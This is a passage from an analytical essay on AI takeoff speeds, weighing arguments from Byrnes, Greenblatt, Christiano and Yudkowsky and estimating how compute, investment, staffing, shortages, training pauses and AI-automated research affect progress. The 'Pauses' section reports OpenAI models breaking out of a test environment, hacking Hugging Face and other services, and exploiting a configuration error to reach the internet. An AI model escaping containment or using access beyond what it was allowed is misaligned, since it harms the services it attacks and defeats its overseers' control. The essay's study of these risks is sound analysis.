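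Byrnes's strongest reply is that the brain proves some algorithm can produce human intelligence. He thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome. But the brain doesn't show that the algorithm would need little compute on computer chips, or that people could soon work it out. In a reply to the essay, Greenblatt said the brain looked far more complex to him than an LLM.

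Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how much computing power a new paradigm would need. Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. Greenblatt expects the first versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. The overhang makes this more likely, because today's data centres would let a crude version work before an efficient one existed.

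### How long the climb past human ability takes

Byrnes argues that little research would remain, comparing the new method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled person is hard, but taking it far beyond that level takes very little extra work.

Greenblatt notes that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same kind, went from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human go player to somewhat better than the best. But he thinks comparisons within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its play by two to four standard deviations of human ability, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

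In the worked example from the first section, effective compute grows 15x a year, so that climb would take between 1.3 and 2.1 years. Greenblatt expects lower returns in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI systems match top human experts. At that rate, the climb would take nearly four years. But a large overhang could shorten it considerably. A team that first got the method working on a thousandth of a leading lab's chips could get 300 times as much compute just by moving to a larger cluster.

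Byrnes challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name the obstacle that would slow it down. Developers could give the AI more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn. If these steps are easy, the obstacle must be something else. Greenblatt answers that researchers would need time to close the thousandfold efficiency gap with the brain, and that the supply of chips could limit them until they did. Byrnes replies that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could look up the details in about 100,000 existing papers. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

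A commenter offered another reason to expect gradual progress. Evolution works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, and researchers should get some benefit from copying a few of them. Another commenter objected that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it from simpler engines.

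LLM history is the best available evidence on how long improvements take, but it is hard to interpret. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern LLM could be explained in thirty pages, yet LLMs took many years of research to reach their present ability. This is good evidence that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. Byrnes could answer that much of the time went into gathering data and building data centres, which the algorithm he envisions wouldn't need. His prediction of a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on his guess about computing power.

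### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

This dispute is older than LLM products. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes through a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback. Christiano's main premises are roughly these:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
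2. The slightly worse AI will affect the world almost as much.
3. Technologies rarely depend on a single secret ingredient, and AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights.
4. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain investment, then half that investment would have been worthwhile six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed the world.

He concludes that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% when he wrote.

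Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will exist but thinks we can infer little from this. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not slightly slower aeroplanes. His favourite counterexample on the size of the effect is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery and far less than 10% of humanity's impact.

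Christiano had answered the chimpanzee example in his essay by arguing that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might be different but doesn't show that it will be. The AI Impacts data give Christiano modest support, since none of the six trends in product performance had a jump equal to a century or more of progress. But the difference between chimpanzees and humans shows that a small change in design can have a huge effect.

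Yudkowsky lists nuclear fission, the Transformer and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) as examples of a secret ingredient. The history of language models partly supports both him and Christiano. A few changes produced most of the reconstructed efficiency gain, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the benefits grew over years as developers added compute, which is closer to Christiano's view.

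Growth in world output may be a poor test of whether a new method improves gradually. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much. If he is right, AI could become steadily more capable for years without a four-year doubling of world output.

Although Christiano argued against a fast takeoff, he gave it about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

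### Greenblatt's range

Greenblatt applies Christiano's reasoning to a new paradigm. He expects its first versions to be weak and thinks developers might combine them with LLMs, so progress would partly continue the old trend. Byrnes doubts that combining them would help. LLMs learn largely by imitating text, and he thinks adding imitation to a brain-like system would hinder its understanding. Greenblatt replies that people learn from imitation too, and that such a system could probably use human data better than people do because it would be exposed to far more of it.

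Greenblatt thinks takeoff would last "more like 6 months to a few years depending on what you're counting", but gives some probability to about a decade. He gives about a 3% chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips goes from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance to AI making a sudden gain, worth at least two years of progress, before it can fully automate AI research.

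He also thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence for a slower takeoff, because only the gradual view predicted it. He counts this as roughly two-to-one evidence, which would lower 50% confidence in a sudden takeoff to 33%, but 90% confidence only to 82%.

Greenblatt's range overlaps with Byrnes's upper limit of two years. They disagree more about how much warning there would be. Greenblatt expects early systems to be useful and visible, while Byrnes thinks superintelligence might arrive before its developers finish testing the new method, let alone release a product.

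### Methods that look modest in small tests

Christiano's point about investors assumes that they can recognise an early version's promise, which may be difficult for methods whose benefits depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that such methods can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may not identify them before spending a lot on compute. Some could even improve large models while making small ones worse.

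The Chinchilla correction, which came two years after the rule it replaced, is a possible example. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes another case. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that attention needs in a Transformer. Early tests used small models that had memory to spare, so the benefit was easy to miss, but the technique later became important in large models. When Josephson's team tried it on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it did not improve training efficiency, while three techniques that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. The example is imperfect because multi-query attention mainly saves memory and may not improve training efficiency even in large models.

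A large gain could stay hidden in small runs. For example, a new method might be 3x as efficient as today's LLMs in a run of 10^21 FLOP and 300x as efficient at 10^27, taken here as the frontier. If the gain grows steadily between those points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.15, close to the 2.1 estimated for the Transformer over the LSTM.

| Compute used to train the new method | Gain over LLMs |
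|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.65x, so the new method is worse |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4x |
| 10^21 FLOP | 3x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 30x |
| 10^27 FLOP | 300x |

A researcher with 10^19 FLOP would reject this method. Even at 10^21 FLOP, bad settings could waste a factor of three in compute and hide the whole gain, because researchers have had years to find good settings for Transformers. With the same bad settings, the researcher would need 27 times as much compute to see a 3x gain.

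Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Here, someone who compared the results at 10^20 and 10^21 could spot the steeper curve and predict the 300x. If they misjudged the exponent by 0.25, they would predict between 95x and 950x, and even the low end would justify a larger test. Josephson replies that leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, much more than most outsiders can afford. This suggests a well-funded lab could recognise the method fairly easily if it chose to test it, while an academic inventor might struggle to prove its value.

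A delay in recognition would make the eventual jump larger. If frontier runs grew 5x a year and nobody noticed the method for two years, its gain at the frontier would be about 880x instead of 300x. At a trend of 15x a year, that is 2.5 years of progress instead of 2.1. The delay would hold AI back for two years and then compress the gain into a shorter time, leaving AI no better than early adoption would have.

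Growing compute also makes such methods easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a bad implementation might then be 100x better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000x for a good one, so it would be hard to miss. Researchers would therefore probably find a hidden method before long if developers kept scaling up and someone kept trying alternatives.

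### One method under each account

According to Alexander, leading labs would ignore the imagined method until LLM progress slowed. If that took two years, and the labs then spent four months comparing alternatives and six months on a full-sized run, the whole lag would be two years and ten months. Alexander expects progress after a stall to continue from the same level at the same rate, but a method like this would produce a jump equal to at least two and a half years of progress. Progress would then be about 20% faster, because the method's advantage would keep growing with compute.

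Byrnes's scenario needs a much more efficient algorithm than this method. To match an LLM trained with 10^27 FLOP, the method would need about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, ten H100s would take 110 years, and 4,000 would take about 100 days. A start-up could afford to use 4,000 H100s, but nobody could run them in a basement. Byrnes imagines reaching human level with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could supply in about two months. An algorithm that efficient might stay obscure for years and then reach superintelligence within his two-year limit.

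Christiano and Greenblatt would expect developers to pursue even the 3x gain because it is worth money. If developers made their runs ten times larger every three months, they would get from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP in 18 months. Assuming LLMs did not improve in the meantime, the new method's best model would be worse than the best existing LLM for about the first year, then catch up and gain a 300x lead in less than six months. The usual trend would produce a gain of about 3.5x in that time. Steady work can therefore produce a sudden change at the frontier. The change would be smoother if developers could build the method into existing LLMs, as Greenblatt expects.

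| Account | Wait before anyone scales the method up | Time from then to its large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Until LLM progress slows, two years in the example | 10 months |
| Byrnes, with a much stronger method | Unknown | Up to two years |
| Christiano and Greenblatt | Short, because small gains attract money | About 18 months |

The wait before scaling is the most uncertain part of the lag. For a method like the imagined one, a lab could end that wait with a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run and would show a 30x gain. The length of the lag would depend largely on whether anyone with that much compute thought the method was worth trying.

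## What an accelerant is: money, computing power, researchers and the brakes on them

More money, chips or researchers would raise the chance that somebody tries a promising method early. All three can be accelerants, but they don't all affect the same stage of AI development. An accelerant may make new methods arrive more often, or shorten the time between a discovery and its large effect. It may also speed up growth within the current method, but this brings AGI closer only if the current method can reach it, or if what developers build for that method carries over to the next one.

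A billion dollars can therefore save a lot of time or none, depending on what it funds. A forecaster who thinks LLMs will reach AGI should care mostly about growth within the current method, while one who thinks they can't should ask whether any of the money funds a search for alternatives to LLMs.

### Graphics chips, ChatGPT and open publication

Graphics chips are hard to classify, because deep learning's reliance on them was one reason to call it a paradigm shift. The supply of chips was an accelerant. Chip companies had spent years improving them for video games, and backpropagation would also have worked on ordinary processors, only more slowly. Designing networks to exploit the chips was part of the new method. As a rough test, something is an accelerant if the method would still have worked without it, but later. The test is less clear in extreme cases, since nobody would train a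 network that took ten years to finish.

The release of ChatGPT was an accelerant. It contained hardly any new technique, but it changed what investors would pay for. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, traces AI's rise as an investment theme to ChatGPT's success in 2022. Much of the money went to LLMs, so the release mainly sped up growth within the current method. It may also have delayed a successor by drawing researchers and chips away from other approaches, though nobody has measured that effect.

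Publishing a technique shortens the lag by letting everyone use it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and finds that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the model, had developed only five of them. Secrecy weakens this accelerant but doesn't remove it, because rivals can narrow their search once they know that something works. OpenAI did not publish its recipe for o1, yet DeepSeek had replicated many of o1's results by January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Both cases mostly helped a follower catch up, though, and publication advances the frontier only when the leaders also borrow from others.

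### Money

Money affects AI progress through what it buys, and at present most of it goes to data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a report on a Turkish investment site. That was 93% more than the $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 total at over $515 billion, probably because he counts leased equipment differently. He also tracks the growth in the companies' spending plans for the year.

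| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent by the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $175.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $132bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $106bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $83.1bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | $496.7bn |

Some of this money goes to things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Training compute also doesn't grow at the same rate as spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending on AI chips doubles every year and that the AI work chips do per dollar grows 1.6x a year, so total AI compute grows about threefold annually. Training compute has grown faster, at about 4x a year, because developers have given a rising share of their chips to training. If that share started at 20% and rose by a third each year, it would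 reach 100% in under six years, and training compute could then grow no faster than total compute.

The money may soon grow more slowly. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144.3 billion more than the companies invested. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Lenders or AI customers would have to supply the difference. If the estimate covers the same four companies, $1,163 billion would be only about 60% more than they plan to spend in 2026.

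### How much computing power a discovery needs

More chips clearly speed up growth within the current method. Whether they also bring the next method sooner depends on how much computing a discovery takes. Barnett collected 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3 and, for each one, added up the operations used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The last column below converts some of his figures into time on a hundred H100s, at the 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip assumed earlier.

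| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 17 minutes |
| Newer way of marking word positions, 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 40 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 4 hours |
| Chinchilla correction, 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 30 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 34 days |
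| Predicting several tokens at once, 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 111 days |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were ways to divide work among many chips. Researchers could check these methods with brief tests if they had enough chips. The largest such test used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have found under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. The share was also about half when hardware was limited to eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

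Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and nobody outside the labs knows how many there were. This matters less for the discoveries that took the least compute. If Google's researchers had made a hundred failed attempts of the same size before finding the Transformer, the total would still be only about 28 hours on a hundred H100s. A bigger weakness is that he counts each innovation equally, although a few produced most of the gain. One of those, the Chinchilla correction, took more than two thousand times as much compute as the Transformer. He also leaves out the closed labs' own inventions and everything that happens after pretraining, including reasoning.

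Josephson concludes nearly the opposite. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain to methods that need large amounts of compute to show their value, and he expects restrictions on chips to delay the discovery of more such methods. DeepSeek-V3 offers some support to both men. US export rules limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek made major improvements despite the shortage, but Josephson points out that the most important ones work best at scale.

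The two accounts fit together if having an idea often takes little computing power but proving its worth takes a lot. If so, a shortage of chips seldom prevents the first discovery of a method, but it delays learning that the method is worth scaling up. More chips would then shorten that delay more than they would speed up the discovery of new methods.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x). Chips' performance per dollar improved only 1.3x a year, so the computing cost of an innovation nearly doubled annually. Researchers may have needed the extra compute, or they may have used it because they had it. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett puts that at 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run in 2025, so a leading lab could easily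 afford it, though most universities could not.

### Why four times the staff is not four times the speed

The research workforce has grown quickly too. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, while the number of staff at Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled. Many of these employees sell or maintain products. The number of machine-learning papers, a rough measure of the wider field's size, has doubled about every two years.

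Adding researchers speeds up research by less than one might expect, partly because they duplicate each other's work. Labs that keep their methods secret have to rediscover what their rivals know, and several teams tend to chase the same promising idea. Economists often represent this with a formula:

research speed = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, speed is proportional to headcount. If λ is one half, speed rises with the square root of headcount, so quadrupling the staff doubles the speed.

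Some work also has to happen in order. A team can't choose its next experiment until it has seen the results of the last one, and adding people doesn't shorten a month-long training run. Suppose 40% of the time between an idea and a finished result is spent waiting like this, and extra people speed up everything else in proportion to their number. Four times the staff would then make the project about 1.8 times as fast, and no number of people could make it more than 2.5 times as fast. More chips might help by shortening the runs.

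Ideas also get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the number of researchers and how much each contributes. Keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the average contribution has fallen by the same factor, halving roughly every ten years. The paper finds similar declines across other industries, products and firms. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* (Clancy) reviews this work alongside other evidence and finds that improvements generally take more and more effort. Yet chips kept improving exponentially for decades because companies hired enough people to offset the decline.

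A timeline based on past trends already assumes this kind of hiring. Hiring brings the milestone forward only if the workforce grows faster than usual, and the effect of a single burst fades. In the example from the first section, compute grows 5x a year, efficiency grows 3x, and the milestone is 5.1 years away. If the labs suddenly quadrupled their research staff and research speed doubled, efficiency would grow 9x a year and the wait would fall to 3.6 years.

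That assumes the speed stays doubled. Suppose instead that the workforce was already doubling every two years, and that this growth was only just enough to keep efficiency improving 3x a year as ideas got harder. The larger workforce would use up the easier ideas sooner. Progress would slow from twice the old pace to about 1.3 times within four years, and the wait would be about 4.1 years. The hiring would save one year instead of one and a half, and even that is an overestimate, because the new staff would have to share the existing chips.

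80,000 Hours expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s as suitable people become scarce, unless AI can do the research by then.

### Shortages

Brakes act in the same places as accelerants. A shortage of equipment first slows growth within the current method, and Microsoft has already run into one. Fitzgerald reports that it cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum. The cut equals only about 0.7% of the four companies' combined plans, or less than four days' growth if spending doubles every year.

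Memory shortages are harder to see in spending figures. AI chips need fast memory that only three companies make in large amounts, and its price rises when it is scarce. If more expensive memory made a finished system cost a quarter more, the same budget would buy a fifth fewer systems. A company could then report record spending while its computing power grew more slowly than before.

Electricity may become a tighter limit. If AI chip sales stay at their current level, 80,000 Hours expects the chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would take that to 40% or more. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, but new power stations would still take time to build.

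The most serious shortage could be in chip manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half its most advanced capacity to them. Once that share has doubled, supply will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. Even if each chip improved by 30% a year, growth in compute would slow to about 50% a year, the rate mentioned in the first section. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. High AI revenue might ease this limit by funding more investment, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years.

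### Pauses

Developers can also slow their own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after smaller ones had resumed. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, that run began on 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

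A month later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for other ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

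OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in all. If they had stopped all AI progress everywhere, they would have delayed the milestone by 25 days, a little over 1% of the 5.1-year wait. The real effect was surely smaller, because some training continued during the August pause and chip factories kept working throughout both. In the example, about 60% of the growth in effective compute, on a log scale, comes from hardware. If hardware growth had continued and only efficiency had stopped improving, the delay would have been about ten days. If a rival was level with OpenAI and never paused, the date when the first company reaches the milestone might not have moved at all.

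Permanent precautions could matter more than the pauses that introduced them. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act. If such measures slowed the whole field by 5% from then on, the wait would grow by about three months, from 5.1 years to almost 5.4. They might also prevent an accident that would lead governments to impose a much longer stop.

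By the same arithmetic, a year-long worldwide pause in training and research would delay progress by only about five months, because developers would return to five times as much hardware. This assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the old rate with no large models to train, which seems unlikely. Barnett thinks a long restriction on compute might also push researchers towards methods that need less of it, and one of those could be the next paradigm.

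## AI that does AI research as an accelerant

A lab that cannot hire enough good researchers may be able to use AI instead. AI labour differs from the other accelerants because each better model can do more of the work of building the next one. If this feedback loop were strong enough, progress would keep speeding up even without more chips or people, a scenario many writers call an intelligence explosion. A weaker loop would still make AI milestones arrive sooner.

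### When AI does part of the research

Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI does 80% of the work of AI research ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 3.6x. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the speed-up could never exceed 5x. If AI does 95% of the work ten times as fast, the speed-up is 6.9x and the limit is 20x. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, even though they are a small share of the work.

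Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into the limit it describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as the company's model, Claude, produced more code, human review of that code became the constraint. The formula assumes that research is a fixed list of tasks, but a lab could get somewhat more out of AI by changing its methods, for instance by running many quick tests instead of one careful one.

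### When AI does all of it

With full automation, no human share is left to set a ceiling. The pace then depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. But doubled efficiency also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month, provided that the gain applies to running models as well as training them and that the added effort is fully productive. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

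2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 years | 27 years |

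At r = 2, the formula implies that any number of doublings would take less than 21 months. That can't be true, so r must fall at some point as methods approach their limits. Even while progress is speeding up at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also observes that improvements in technology in general can arrive sooner even as they get harder to make.

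Duplicated work makes both outcomes milder. If research speed rises only with the square root of the number of AI researchers, the ratios become 0.84 at r = 2 and 1.16 at r = 0.7. The dividing line stays at r = 1, because estimates of r from past research already include the effect of duplication.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate r in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both on a log scale. They count staff and computing power as effort and assume it has tripled every year. Efficiency has also roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1, which is the dividing line. Other efficiency estimates they list would put r well above or well below 1.

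| Efficiency growth per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, at small scale | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 2.5x, at frontier scale | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3x, pretraining | 1 | 1 |
| 10x, pretraining and everything after it | 2.1 | 0.70 |

The growth of effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much money it represents. Including it would lower r. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the historical record whether fully automated research would accelerate.

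### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed public measure of AI's role in AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5.

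Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that labs have no standard method for such measurements. Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how much faster the work went.

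The 26% alone would not imply a large speed-up, because research would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI did that share instantly and nothing else changed. The 90% could matter more. If AI made all of that work four times as fast, research would go about 3.1 times as fast, even with people still directing most of it.

In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. By October, The Indian Express reports, staff using the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026)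 had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

People can also work faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, because AI leads people to do quick tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. The workers estimated the gain in value at only 1.4x to 2x.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce instead of from self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, the amount of code could at most double, however fast coding became. Since it rose eightfold, coding and other work must be partly interchangeable, and Kwa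 concludes that a researcher's useful output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old. A commenter argued that developers now test more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028, and that the company claims to be "making strong progress". This target doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does now.

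### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

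The best outside evidence so far is METR's November estimate that Anthropic had progressed at 1.9x its earlier rate since October 2025. METR staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3x or 3x, and they thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

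The result depends considerably on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post on the assessment, gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across alternative choices, and 1.4x when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, and that the benchmarks favour tasks a program can easily check.

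If the 1.9x is right, research probably sped up by more than that, because METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. In the first section's example, compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast with compute still growing 5x, efficiency would have to improve 34x a year, which is 3.2 times the old pace on a log scale. That is close to the 3.1x speedup from AI making 90% of the work four times as fast. METR's finding therefore doesn't require AI to do research on its own, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from assistance.

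A constant 1.9x speed-up would be a change in rate, however, while a growing feedback loop should raise the figure with each generation of models. Published estimates have risen this autumn from at least 1.5x to 1.7x and then 1.9x, but the last increase came from adding newer, unreleased models to the data, so the three figures are weak evidence of a trend. Redactions keep outsiders from checking further. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

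### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so those 4.5 points would have to make research twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Using the productivity gains that engineers reported, they estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point, so 4.5 points make research only 1.5 times as productive. They stress that this calculation is very rough and that the gain per point has been rising. The estimate also relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

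A loop of this strength can amplify gains from other sources, but it cannot keep accelerating progress by itself. When more staff or chips improve AI, the better AI produces a further improvement about 0.6 times as large, which produces another, and so on. The total gain, measured on a log scale, eventually reaches about 2.4 times the original. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the company's staff and chips stopped growing.

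A stronger loop could also end quickly. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. The paper gives the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their capacity, where utilization can only double. AI may help most with this sort of optimization because the results are quick to check.

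Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's index that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which makes this easy to imagine, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest for AI, and under Amdahl's law they would increasingly limit the speed of research.

### Compute for experiments

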